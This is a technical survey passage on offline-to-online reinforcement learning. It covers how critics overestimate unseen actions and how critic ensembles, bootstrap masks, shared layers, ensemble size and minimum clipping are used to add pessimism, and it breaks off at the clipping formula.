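# Critic ensembles and value clipping against overestimation of unseen actions in offline-to-online reinforcement learning

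## Why a critic overrates actions missing from its data

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent uses the rewards that follow its actions to learn which actions to choose. Usually the agent learns online, by repeatedly acting, recording what happened and learning from the record. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns without acting, using only a fixed dataset that some other process collected, such as a robot's logs or patients' treatment histories. In offline-to-online learning, the agent trains on such a dataset first and then continues with data it collects by acting.

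Most such agents rely on a critic (or Q-function), a network that estimates an action's long-term reward. The critic gives an estimate for any action, including out-of-distribution actions, which are rare or absent in the dataset for states like the current one. The dataset therefore contains little or no evidence to correct these estimates, and training tends to favour the ones that are too high. Researchers have responded mainly with pessimism, deliberately lowering value estimates where the data give little support. One way is to train a critic ensemble, several critics for the same task, and distrust actions on which their estimates differ. Another is to clip the estimates to the lowest among the critics or to the range of returns the task allows.

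### The critic and its target

Formally the environment is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes a state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r$ and arrives in a next state $s'$. One such record, $(s, a, r, s')$, is a transition, and a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ is a collection of transitions. The policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Later rewards count for less: with a discount $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the return from a run of steps is

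$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t .$$

The critic estimates the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t \;\Big|\; s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\Big].$$

Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial on the field, derive from this definition the recursion that lets a critic learn from single transitions. The value of an action equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever the policy does next. That sum, with the critic's own estimate standing in for the unknown second part, is the temporal-difference (TD) target:

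$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'), \qquad a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s').$$

Training shrinks the squared gap $(Q(s,a) - y)^2$. Where a transition ends the episode, the target is simply $r$. Implementations usually compute $y$ with a copy of the critic that lags behind the one in training, so that the target does not move at every step. An actor-critic method adds a second network, the actor, which represents the policy. Its training moves it toward actions that the critic rates highly:

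$$\pi \leftarrow \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D},\, a \sim \pi(\cdot\mid s)}\big[Q(s,a)\big].$$

Reinforcement learning researchers use "bootstrapping" to mean training a critic on its own estimates in this way. In statistics, it means drawing new samples from a dataset with replacement, refitting the estimator on each, and using the spread of the results to judge how much the estimate depends on the particular dataset. Work on critic ensembles uses both senses, often on the same page. The statistical sense gives the name to the bootstrap mask, a random 0/1 label that sets which critics train on which transition. The term "bootstrapping error" in the offline literature uses the reinforcement learning sense, in which the critic's own estimate is part of the TD target.

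### How one wrong estimate spreads

The TD update takes $s$, $a$, $r$ and $s'$ from the dataset, but $a'$ from the actor. If $a'$ resembles actions in the dataset taken from states like $s'$, the critic has trained on similar inputs, which gives its estimate some support. Otherwise the critic has to extrapolate, and the data do little to constrain its estimate. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named the resulting mistake extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*.

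Extrapolation errors need not be biased upward on their own; selecting actions by their estimated value creates the bias. Suppose five actions in some state are each worth exactly 10, and the critic rates them 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12. The errors average to zero, but an actor that correctly maximises the critic's estimate picks the action rated 12, which puts an error of +2 into the target. The effect is stronger with continuous actions, because training moves the actor towards higher estimates across the whole action space, and it can end up wherever the critic's estimate is wrongly high.

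When an unseen action makes the target too high, the update then raises the estimate for $(s, a)$, even though the dataset contains that pair. Later updates spread the error to the state-action pairs that lead into $s$, and so on back toward the start of the episode.

A small calculation shows how much damage this can do. Suppose that in every next state the actor picks an action which the critic overrates by 1 point more than it overrates the actions in the dataset. Let $e_k$ be the error on dataset actions after $k$ backups, a backup being one round of copying targets into estimates. Then

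$$e_{k+1} = \gamma\,(e_k + 1).$$

If the error starts at zero and $\gamma = 0.99$, it grows to 0.99, 1.97 and 2.94 over the first three backups, passes 62 after a hundred, and converges to $0.99/(1-0.99) = 99$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it would converge to 9. If no reward exceeds 1, the largest possible return at $\gamma = 0.99$ is 100, so an error of one point per backup grows to nearly the largest possible return.

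Once the error has settled, the critic's estimate equals its target and the TD loss is zero, so a low training loss is not evidence that the values are sound. The calculation is a mild case because it holds the extra error fixed. If the critic instead overrates the chosen action by 2% of its current estimate, each backup multiplies the inherited value by $0.99 \times 1.02 = 1.0098$, and positive estimates grow without limit. Whether a network extrapolates this way depends partly on its architecture.

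Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, wrote down the general rule for Q-learning, in which the policy simply takes the highest-rated action. With $\zeta_k$ for the total error after iteration $k$ and $\delta_k$ for the error newly made in fitting the target,

$$\zeta_k(s,a) \le \delta_k(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\big].$$

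Training directly reduces $\delta_k$ only where there is data. Because the bound takes a maximum over $a'$, a single badly estimated action can dominate it, however well the critic fits the rest. If every $\delta_k$ is 1, the limit is 100 instead of 99, because here the new error is added after discounting rather than before.

### The evidence from 2018 to 2020

Off-policy algorithms can learn from data that another policy produced, so in principle they should work on a fixed dataset. Fujimoto and colleagues tested this with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an actor-critic method with one critic, on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They trained it without interaction on three kinds of data. The first was everything an earlier agent had experienced over a million steps with heavy exploration noise. The second was a million transitions from a trained expert. The third was a buffer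 shared by two agents that trained at the same time, though only one of them acted and added data to it.

DDPG did badly on all three. On the expert data it soon drifted to actions the expert never took, and its value estimates diverged. On the broad, noisy data the estimates were still highly unstable. The shared buffer was the most telling test because both agents used the same algorithm and the same data, yet the one that never acted did much worse in every trial. Since data quality and the learning rule were the same for both, the gap arose because the passive agent lacked data that matched its own choices.

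Fujimoto and colleagues attributed extrapolation error to missing state-action pairs, biased estimates of random transitions when the dataset has few samples of them, and a training loss that weights transitions by how common they are in the dataset rather than by how often the current policy would encounter them. Their method, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), trains a generative model to propose actions like those in the dataset and uses the critic to choose only among slightly adjusted versions of these proposals.

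In the paper that introduced BEAR (bootstrapping error accumulation reduction), Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern in soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used online method. When SAC was trained offline on expert data for HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, its returns were negative while its critic predicted very large positive ones. Adding more expert data did not fix this, so the problem differs from ordinary overfitting. Levine and colleagues note that the return first rises and then falls sharply as gradient updates accumulate. They call this fall "unlearning", a term later work uses for the drop in performance when online learning starts.

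Kumar and colleagues, who proposed BEAR, argued that BCQ keeps the policy too close to the data. If a nearly random policy collected the data, imitating its action frequencies produces a nearly random agent, even though the data cover every action and could support a very good agent. BEAR therefore only requires the policy to avoid actions whose probability under the data-collecting policy falls below a threshold. Every form of pessimism faces some version of the tradeoff in BEAR's error bound. Permitting more actions allows more extrapolation error, but permitting fewer may exclude the best policy.

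The diagnosis also held for games with a few discrete actions. On several Atari games, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that existing methods performed worse than the policy that produced the data, and that the best-performing methods also had stable value estimates. This is a correlation, but it is consistent with the Hopper experiments.

Later theory shows that offline learning can fail even with linear critics, so neural networks are not the only cause. Che (2025) surveys these results in *A Tutorial*. In supervised learning, a reasonable number of samples is enough if the model can represent the true function and the data cover every direction of the input features. In offline reinforcement learning, there are counterexamples in which the data meet the same condition and the model can represent the values of every policy, yet no algorithm succeeds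 without an impractical amount of data. Che attributes part of the difference to training on estimated values, whose biases compound from step to step.

### What acting repairs and what the switch changes

In online training, an overestimate tends to be short-lived. The agent tries the overrated action, receives less than the critic predicted, and stores the transition, and the next updates lower the estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues note that the error may even help, since it leads the agent to explore states and actions it knows little about. With a fixed dataset, the agent never tries the action, so further updates only recompute targets from the same unsupported estimate. More data from the same source won't correct it if they leave out the same actions.

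A result on imitation learning explains why even a modest amount of an agent's own experience can matter so much. Levine and colleagues compare two learners that receive the optimal action as a label in every training state and err with probability $\epsilon$ on states like those they trained on. The best possible bound on mistakes over $H$ steps grows as $H^2\epsilon$ for a learner trained only on another policy's states, but as $H\epsilon$ for one that gets labels in the states it visits itself. Over 1,000 steps with an error rate of one in a thousand, that is about 1,000 mistakes versus about one. These are worst-case bounds, and the result doesn't involve a critic.

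Offline-to-online learning tries to get this benefit without starting from scratch. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as two algorithms in sequence. An offline algorithm turns the dataset into a pretrained policy, $\pi_0 = A_{\text{off}}(\mathcal{D})$. An online algorithm $A_{\text{on}}$ then starts from $\pi_0$, interacts with the environment and produces a final policy $\pi_N$. According to *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026), the first phase is meant to make the second more efficient.

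The switch from offline to online training changes the data, though the environment stays the same. During offline training, the critic is trained only on states from the dataset, and only the next action in the target can be unfamiliar. Once the agent acts, its policy determines which states it reaches. A small departure from the recorded behaviour leads to a state the dataset covers thinly, where the actor has had little training and departs further. The new transitions are then used for training, and computing their targets requires evaluating the critic at next states, as well as next actions, that may be absent from its earlier training data.

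In recent work on robots, *Robo-ValueRL* (2026) links poor coverage of the states and actions met after deployment to miscalibrated critics and unstable updates, and *FORCE* (2026) attributes an initial collapse in performance to the same mismatch between data and deployment. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* traces failures of fine-tuning to exploding TD error on the offline data and to diverging value estimates. The chance to correct an overestimate by acting therefore does not make the critic safe, because each correction requires the agent to take a bad action, and the critic may by then have spread the error to other estimates. The offline restraint cannot simply be kept unchanged, since *FORCE* observes that holding the policy strictly to the dataset's behaviour also prevents the exploration needed to correct overestimates.

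### The test tasks

Much of the evidence on these methods comes from a few simulated tasks. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, published a suite of datasets with a common scale:

$$\text{normalised score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{score} - \text{random score}}{\text{expert score} - \text{random score}} .$$

Uniformly random actions earn 0 and a reference expert earns 100, so a negative score is worse than random.

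The D4RL locomotion tasks use three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. Their data come from an untrained policy ("random"), a partly trained one ("medium"), the whole training history up to that level ("medium-replay"), or an equal mixture of expert and weaker behaviour ("medium-expert"). In AntMaze, a four-legged robot must cross a maze for a single reward at the goal, and the agent must combine pieces of recorded paths into a route. Adroit uses a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom that hammers a nail, opens a door, twirls a pen or moves a ball. Its "human" datasets hold only 25 demonstrations per task. In Kitchen, a robot arm must put several objects, such as a microwave and a kettle, into a required arrangement, and no recorded trajectory in the "mixed" dataset completes the whole task. These datasets remain in use, and *Minari* (2026) describes a public collection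 that includes 31 of them.

OGBench (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) is a newer, harder benchmark built for agents that must reach any goal on request. It also has 410 single-task variants with ordinary rewards, including mazes, cube stacking, a scene with drawers and locks, and button puzzles. The longest D4RL AntMaze task takes at least about 400 steps, compared with about 1,000 for its OGBench counterpart and 3,000 for the humanoid version. Longer tasks are harder for a critic because value has to pass back through more targets, each of which can add error. In current practice, described in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026), experimenters fix one of five goals per environment, relabel the dataset's rewards for that goal, and end the episode when the agent reaches it.

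### Two baselines: CQL and IQL

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) keeps the TD loss and adds a penalty. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add the term

$$\alpha\big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mathcal{D}}[Q(s,a)]\big),$$

where $\mu$ favours actions that the critic currently rates highly; minimising it pushes those estimates down and pulls the estimates for dataset actions up. With a large enough $\alpha$, and under the conditions of their proofs, the estimated value of the policy lies below its true value. The lower bound can lie too far below, and Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, propose a successor that uses multi-step targets to reduce this excess.

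Implicit Q-learning (IQL) never asks the critic about unseen actions during training. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, train a second network $V(s)$ on dataset actions only, with the loss

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,|\tau - \mathbf{1}(Q(s,a) < V(s))|\,(Q(s,a) - V(s))^2\,\big],$$

and use $r + \gamma V(s')$ as the critic's target. With $\tau = 0.9$ an estimate above $V$ weighs nine times as much as one below it, so $V$ settles near the value of the better recorded actions. The actor then imitates the dataset, with more weight on actions whose estimate exceeds $V$. The lesson that the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws is that an agent can improve on its data without maximising over unsupported actions.

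In 2020, Kumar, Zhou and colleagues tabulated scores for CQL, behavioural cloning (imitation of the recorded actions) and SAC trained offline with no safeguard designed for a fixed dataset. The scores show how much a safeguard helps and in which cases.

| D4RL dataset | SAC, offline | Behavioural cloning | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-random | 30.5 | 2.1 | 35.4 |
| hopper-random | 11.3 | 9.8 | 10.8 |
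| walker2d-random | 4.1 | 1.6 | 7.0 |
| halfcheetah-medium | −4.3 | 36.1 | 44.4 |
| hopper-medium | 0.8 | 29.0 | 58.0 |
| walker2d-medium | 0.9 | 6.6 | 79.2 |

SAC performs about as well as CQL on random data, which cover the actions so widely that the actor chooses few actions outside them. On the narrower medium data, SAC does no better than random behaviour, even though a far more capable policy generated those data. Wide coverage does not guarantee success, as DDPG's failure on the noisy Hopper data showed, but a critic without protection against overestimation is at greater risk when the data contain competent, repetitive behaviour.

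Kumar and colleagues also compared the critics' predicted values with the returns the policies actually earned. On hopper-medium, CQL's prediction was 7.5 too low. They tested minimum clipping too, which uses the lowest estimate among several critics and was already a standard precaution in online learning. Its prediction was too high by 26 trillion with two critics, 438 million with four, 1.1 trillion with ten, and still 885,000 with twenty.

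## Building the ensemble: separate networks, shared layers and bootstrap masks

A critic ensemble guards against an overestimate only if some of its critics avoid it. If five critics all rate an unseen action 3 points too high, the lowest estimate is also 3 points too high, and their disagreement (the standard deviation of the five estimates) is zero. The critics therefore need to be set up so that training makes their estimates agree on recorded actions but leaves them different on unseen ones.

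### What makes critics differ

The cheapest source is the random initial weights. An untrained network already gives every state and action some arbitrary value, and training corrects those values mainly near the data. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, a study of ensembles in offline reinforcement learning, analyse this with the theory of infinitely wide networks, for which the result of training has a closed form. Suppose critic $i$ starts as the function $Q_i^{(0)}$ and then fits fixed targets $y$ on the recorded state-action pairs $X$. Its estimate for another pair $x$ becomes

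$$Q_i(x) = C_x\,y + \big(Q_i^{(0)}(x) - C_x\,Q_i^{(0)}(X)\big),$$

where the row of weights $C_x$ expresses how strongly the network generalises from each recorded pair to $x$. The first term is the same for all critics. The bracket is what remains of the random starting function, and all the disagreement comes from it. On a recorded pair it is zero, but for an action unlike any in the data much of it can survive.

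Finite networks behave less neatly, but experiments on them support the same conclusion. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) found in *Deep Ensembles* that networks trained from different random initializations tend to reach distinct solutions. These networks' predictions were less correlated than those of variants sampled around a single trained network.

Ensemble members that differ only in their starting weights end up with no disagreement when the training problem has a single best solution, because they all converge to it. Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022) prove this for regularised linear regression in *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation*.

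Separate minibatches are a second source of variation among the critics. Each critic draws its own random batches, so the critics train on the same data in different orders. This adds noise to their training, but every critic still has access to all the data. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed measuring uncertainty with plain ensembles of networks and found random initialization and shuffled data sufficient in practice.

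A fixed random prior function gives more control. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proposed combining such functions with bootstrapped ensembles. Each critic becomes the sum of a trainable network $f_k$ and a second random network $p_k$ whose weights never change:

$$Q_k(s,a) = f_k(s,a) + \beta\,p_k(s,a).$$

Suppose two critics with $\beta = 1$ have priors of $+2$ and $-1$ at a recorded action whose target is 10. Their trainable parts learn 8 and 11, so both critics output 10. At an unseen action, the priors might be $-3$ and $+4$. If the trainable parts still output about 8 and 11, the estimates are about 5 and 15. Random starting weights can also make the critics disagree at unseen actions, but long training can remove that effect, whereas the prior stays and $\beta$ sets its size.

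Distinguishing predictions of a single outcome from joint predictions of several outcomes helps show what priors add. An ensemble may give a coin a 50% chance of heads because every member assigns heads a 50% chance, or because half the members predict heads on every toss and half predict tails. The forecast for one toss is the same in both cases, but the joint forecast for several tosses differs because in the second case all the tosses should match. Only joint predictions capture uncertainty due to missing knowledge, which is what critic disagreement should track.

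Dwaracherla and colleagues compared ensembles with a single network on synthetic classification problems with 100 input dimensions. When they evaluated predictions for one input at a time, they could not distinguish any of the ensembles from the single network. On joint predictions, with settings tuned for each problem, ensembles with random starts did somewhat better than the single network, and ensembles with priors did much better. *The Neural Testbed* (2021) also reports that priors were crucial to better joint predictions. Neither result comes from a trained critic, though Dwaracherla and colleagues expect many of their claims to extend to reinforcement learning.

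If each critic trains towards a target computed from its own estimate, a small initial difference between critics carries into their next targets and can grow. Supervised models lack this further source of difference. Some methods also add a loss that encourages the critics' gradients to differ.

### Bootstrap masks step by step

A bootstrap mask makes critics differ by withholding different data from each. With $K$ critics and keep-probability $p$, the procedure is:

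1. For every transition $i$ and critic $k$, draw a label $m_{i,k}$ that is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise.
2. Store the $K$ labels with the transition.
3. At each update, multiply every critic's squared TD error by its label:

$$L_k = \frac{\sum_{i \in B} m_{i,k}\,\big(Q_k(s_i,a_i) - y_{i,k}\big)^2}{\max\big(1, \sum_{i \in B} m_{i,k}\big)},$$

where $B$ is the minibatch.

4. Once the agent acts, draw and store labels for each new transition as it enters the buffer.

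A label of 0 removes the transition from that critic's gradient. The denominator averages over the transitions that remain, so a lower keep-probability does not shrink the average update. Here is one possible draw for four transitions, five critics and $p = 0.5$:

| Transition | Critic 1 | Critic 2 | Critic 3 | Critic 4 | Critic 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
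| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If critic 1 has squared errors of 4, 9, 1 and 16 on the four transitions, its masked loss is $(4 + 1)/2 = 2.5$. Without the mask it would be 7.5, mostly because of transition D, which critic 1 will never train on.

The classical bootstrap instead draws $M$ transitions with replacement from a dataset of $M$. A given transition appears at least once with probability $1 - (1 - 1/M)^M$, which approaches $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%. For a million transitions and five critics, the two schemes compare as follows.

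| Expected number of distinct transitions | Masks, $p = 0.5$ | Sampling with replacement |
|---|---|---|
| In one critic's data | 500,000 | 632,000 |
| In the data of both critics in a given pair | 250,000 | 400,000 |
| In no critic's data | 31,000 | 6,700 |

Masks with a keep-probability of 0.5 discard more data than the bootstrap but introduce about the same variation. Sampling with replacement gives each transition a random number of copies, with mean 1 and variance close to 1. A mask at 0.5, rescaled to an average weight of 1, gives each transition a weight of 0 or 2, which also has mean 1 and variance 1. For a keep-probability of $p$, the variance is $(1-p)/p$. For a simple statistic such as an average, a keep-probability of 0.8 therefore produces about half the bootstrap's spread between estimates, and 0.9 about a third. *SENTINEL* (2021), which trains an ensemble of reinforcement learning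 agents' value estimators, kept each transition with probability one third, which introduces more variation than the bootstrap.

Storing the masks is easy to overlook, but if the program redraws them whenever it samples a transition, every critic eventually trains on all the data, and the masks do little more than separate minibatches would. *Uncertainty-sensitive Learning and Planning with Ensembles* (2019) tested both stored and redrawn masks. Stored masks helped on three tasks, including a toy version of the game Montezuma's Revenge and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban with a single board. For Sokoban with many boards, redrawn masks helped instead.

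Masking individual transitions often withholds little information, because neighbouring transitions in an episode are nearly alike and a critic can infer the value of a masked one from the next. Masking whole episodes for each critic withholds more, but may withhold too much on a small dataset. With the 25 demonstrations of an Adroit "human" dataset and $p = 0.5$, each critic would train on about 12 or 13. Shared targets also weaken masks, because a critic's target then depends on critics that did train on the withheld transition.

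### The bootstrap that used no bootstrap

Bootstrap masks were first used in deep reinforcement learning for exploration. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) extended the deep Q-network (DQN), a method that learns to play Atari games from the screen. The network has a shared trunk of convolutional layers and ten separate "heads", each a critic with its own target. At the start of each episode, the agent picks one head at random and chooses the actions with the highest value under that head until the episode ends. If the head overestimates the value of an unexplored region, the agent goes there and collects data that can correct the estimate. Offline pessimism instead uses disagreement between critics to keep the agent away from such regions.

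On a small regression problem with noisy data, Osband and colleagues found that resampling the data was essential for sensible uncertainty estimates. On Atari, however, the agent performed about equally well at every keep-probability $p$ they tried, and every version beat DQN. They chose $p = 1$ to save computation, since a lower value needs about $1/p$ times as many updates from shared minibatches. As *UCB Exploration via Q-Ensembles* (2017) notes, the heads then trained on the same samples and differed only in their initial weights, so the results that made bootstrapped DQN well known did not use bootstrap resampling.

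Osband and colleagues call the finding strange and suggest three reasons for it. The heads have different targets and different random initial weights, so they generalise differently even from the same data. Atari is deterministic, so the recorded transitions contain no noise for resampling to capture. The agent also collects so many frames that even masks at 0.5 might leave the heads with similar information. The first two reasons also apply to many offline benchmarks, since the D4RL robots run in a deterministic physics simulator, but the third does not apply to a small fixed dataset.

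### Whether masks are worth the lost data

Much of the evidence against masks comes from image classification. *Why M Heads are Better than One* (Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2015) compared ensembles of four or five networks that differed in their random initial weights, their resampled training data, or both. The table gives the accuracy of the averaged predictions in percent. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sets of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet is a much larger collection.

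| Dataset and network | Single network | Random starts | Resampled data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77.1 | 80.7 | 78.4 | 79.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.2 | 66.5 | 62.1 | 61.7 |
| ImageNet, CaffeNet | 56.8 | 59.9 | 57.5 | 57.4 |
| ImageNet, Network in Network | 58.9 | 64.1 | 55.0 | 60.5 |

Random initialization alone gave the highest accuracy in every comparison, and adding resampling always lowered it. To find out why, Lee and colleagues retrained the CIFAR-10 ensembles on 31,500 distinct images, about 63% of the set. Accuracy fell by about as much as it had with resampling, so most of the loss came from the missing images. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* also reports worse results with resampling. In *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?*, Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020) adjusted for the share of distinct examples and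 still found no benefit over simpler baselines.

In an ablation in *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) added masks to bootstrapped DQN on several Atari games, and performance fell. The mask parameter was 0.75, but the paper's text treats this as the share of data kept and a figure caption as the share dropped, so it is unclear how much data the masks removed. Masks also shrink each critic's effective batch, and Lin and colleagues could not separate that effect from the loss of data or the extra diversity.

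Their main finding is that diversity can also hurt performance when every critic has its own policy. When ten such members share one buffer, each trains mostly on data from the other nine. In most of the 55 Atari games tested, a member acting alone did worse than an ordinary single agent trained on the same amount of experience. A vote among the members often recovered the loss. An offline-to-online run with one actor avoids this problem, but a run that gives each critic its own actor may not.

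Bootstrap masks are meant to keep critics from all fitting the same noise in the rewards, which may lead them to agree on a wrong value. Critics trained on different samples fit different noise, so their disagreement shows how far the estimate depends on chance. For linear regression, Dwaracherla and colleagues prove that an infinitely large ensemble with priors and suitably perturbed data matches the exact Bayesian answer. An unbiased ensemble with priors but no data perturbation generally cannot match it when the signal-to-noise ratio differs between input directions.

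Their experiments fit the theory. On ordinary CIFAR-10, which has little label noise, masks did not improve a well-tuned ensemble of ten networks with priors, and a keep-probability of 0.5 made it worse. To make some classes noisier than others, they then relabelled a quarter of the images in five of the ten classes. With this change, keep-probabilities of 0.75 and 0.9 clearly improved joint predictions, while the priors had almost no effect. In a simulated bandit, a decision problem with a single step, the version with priors and resampling made the best choices, followed by the version with priors alone. Masks also helped on the synthetic problems when the same setting was used for all of them.

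Dwaracherla and colleagues object that Nixon and colleagues tested small ensembles on data with little noise and scored predictions for one input at a time. The objection has merit because accuracy on photographs measures the quality of the ensemble's average prediction, while pessimism depends on the spread between its members. But it does not explain the Atari result, which was measured by the agent's score. What plain ensembles capture is still an open question. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) returns to it and points out that an estimate may cover only some sources of uncertainty, which include limited data, a misspecified model and noisy optimisation.

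Separate random starts are therefore the sensible default for a critic ensemble. Masks are worth testing when rewards or transitions are noisy and the dataset is large, and a keep-probability of 0.8 or 0.9 is less risky than 0.5. In *Bayesian Design Principles for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2024) use resampled data for another purpose, to choose among plausible policies once the agent acts.

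### Sharing layers to save computation

Separate networks multiply the cost of the critic, and several designs try to avoid this by sharing weights. The multi-head design that Ghasemipour and colleagues tested is one network whose last layer outputs $N$ estimates instead of one. A multi-input multi-output network (MIMO) also widens the first layer, so that it takes $N$ inputs side by side and returns $N$ estimates. In a batch ensemble, the critics share a weight matrix $W$ in each layer, and critic $i$ rescales its rows and columns with two vectors of its own:

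$$W_i = W \circ (r_i s_i^{\top}),$$

where $\circ$ multiplies matching entries. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, the critics share 65,536 weights and each adds only 512 numbers.

Ghasemipour and colleagues compared these three designs with separate networks in their offline method, Model Standard-deviation Gradients (MSG), which trains the actor on the critics' mean estimate minus a multiple of their disagreement. On the D4RL locomotion tasks with four critics, the three designs performed about as well as separate networks, and batch ensembles did best of the three. On AntMaze, all three failed in most settings, with both 4 and 64 critics. The AntMaze runs used two random seeds per setting, compared with five for separate networks, so they are weak evidence for ranking the three designs, although the failure recurred across designs and ensemble sizes.

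The savings are large only for large ensembles. The table gives training speed on one graphics processor relative to a single critic with a CQL-style penalty.

| Design | 4 critics | 64 critics |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| Multi-head | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| MIMO | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Batch ensemble | 0.72 | 0.29 |

Four separate networks take about 1.6 times as long as one, and 64 take about nine times as long. CQL ran at 0.27, slower than MSG with four separate critics. These critics were small, with three layers of 256 units, and the slowdown from separate networks may be larger in a model that processes images or text. Sharing layers gave a smaller saving in the Atari runs of Lin and colleagues, where a single agent took about 2 days, ten separate networks took 3.5, and ten that shared three layers took 3.

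Shared layers probably fail on AntMaze because they remove the disagreement between critics that pessimism depends on, although the comparison does not establish the cause. If only the last layer differs, each critic is a linear function of the same features. When the shared layers represent an unseen action the same way as a familiar one, each head gives both actions the same estimate, so the unseen action adds no disagreement. Fitting a head to given features is also a linear regression, where different random starts may leave no lasting difference between heads.

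Accuracy is less sensitive to sharing. In the ImageNet experiments of Lee and colleagues, sharing the first one or two layers preserved or slightly improved accuracy, from 64.1% to as much as 65.7% for one network type. For the other type, an ensemble that shared all five convolutional layers did worse than a single network. The heads of bootstrapped DQN fall between these designs, since each has its own hidden layer of 512 units. Lin and colleagues found that sharing more layers improved each member but made the members' votes more alike, which reduced the gain from voting. These results are a reason, when layers must be shared, to share the early ones and leave each critic more than a final layer.

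### How many critics

The best number of critics depends on the task. On the locomotion data, Ghasemipour and colleagues saw no noticeable change between 4 and 64 critics. They attribute this to the datasets, which resemble demonstrations for imitation and have too little variety for a larger ensemble to help. On the medium and large AntMaze tasks, they tested 1, 4, 16 and 64 critics, trying several strengths of pessimism and of an added CQL-style penalty at each size. Larger ensembles generally did better, most clearly in the large mazes. The scores below are means for the best setting at each size, with standard deviations across runs.

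| AntMaze dataset | 4 critics | 64 critics |
|---|---|---|
| umaze | 98.6 ± 1.4 | 97.8 ± 1.2 |
| umaze-diverse | 76.6 ± 7.6 | 81.8 ± 3.0 |
| medium-play | 83.0 ± 7.1 | 89.6 ± 2.2 |
| medium-diverse | 83.0 ± 6.2 | 88.6 ± 2.6 |
| large-play | 46.8 ± 14.7 | 72.6 ± 7.0 |
| large-diverse | 58.2 ± 9.6 | 71.4 ± 12.2 |

Each entry in the table is the best of several settings, so the scores overstate how well both ensemble sizes typically perform. Four critics were more sensitive to the choice of setting, especially in the large mazes, so a large ensemble helps someone who cannot search over settings more than the scores suggest. Very small ensembles also relied more on the CQL-style penalty. Even so, four critics beat the published IQL scores of 39.6 and 47.5 on the two large mazes.

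Sampling error is one possible explanation. If the critics' errors were independent and normally distributed, a standard deviation computed from four critics would typically be off by about 40%, from 16 by 18% and from 64 by 9%. Training the actor on a penalised estimate favours actions on which the critics happen to agree, and chance agreement is common with only four critics. Real critics share data and architecture, so their errors are correlated and adding critics helps less than it would if the errors were independent. The number of critics needed also depends on how their estimates are used. With minimum clipping, some Hopper datasets have needed as many as 500.

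In a newer test, *BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026), ten critics gave no clear gain over five. The critics predict safety costs, and the method penalises actions on which they disagree. It uses five critics and redraws their masks at every minibatch with a keep-probability of 0.8. A single critic, which has no disagreement to penalise, gave the most variable results on rare high costs. The agent learns online from fresh data, so the result is weak evidence about long mazes learned from a fixed dataset. In supervised learning, *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* argues that one larger network can match an ensemble's benefits. Methods that need disagreement cannot make that substitution, because a single critic with one output provides none.

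## Turning disagreement into a penalty

Disagreement between critics protects an agent only if training makes use of it. Suppose five critics rate two actions in the same state, one that the dataset contains and one that it does not:

| Action | Critic 1 | Critic 2 | Critic 3 | Critic 4 | Critic 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen | 12 | 4 | 9 | 15 | 5 | 9.0 | 4.1 |
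| Seen | 8 | 7.5 | 8.2 | 7.8 | 8 | 7.9 | 0.2 |

The unseen action has a higher mean because two critics estimate its value at 12 and 15. An actor trained on the mean would choose it, although another critic estimates its value at 4. Pessimistic methods replace the mean with a number that falls as the estimates spread out.

Minimum clipping uses the lowest estimate among the critics:

$$Q_{\min}(s,a) = \min_{i} Q_i(s,a).$$

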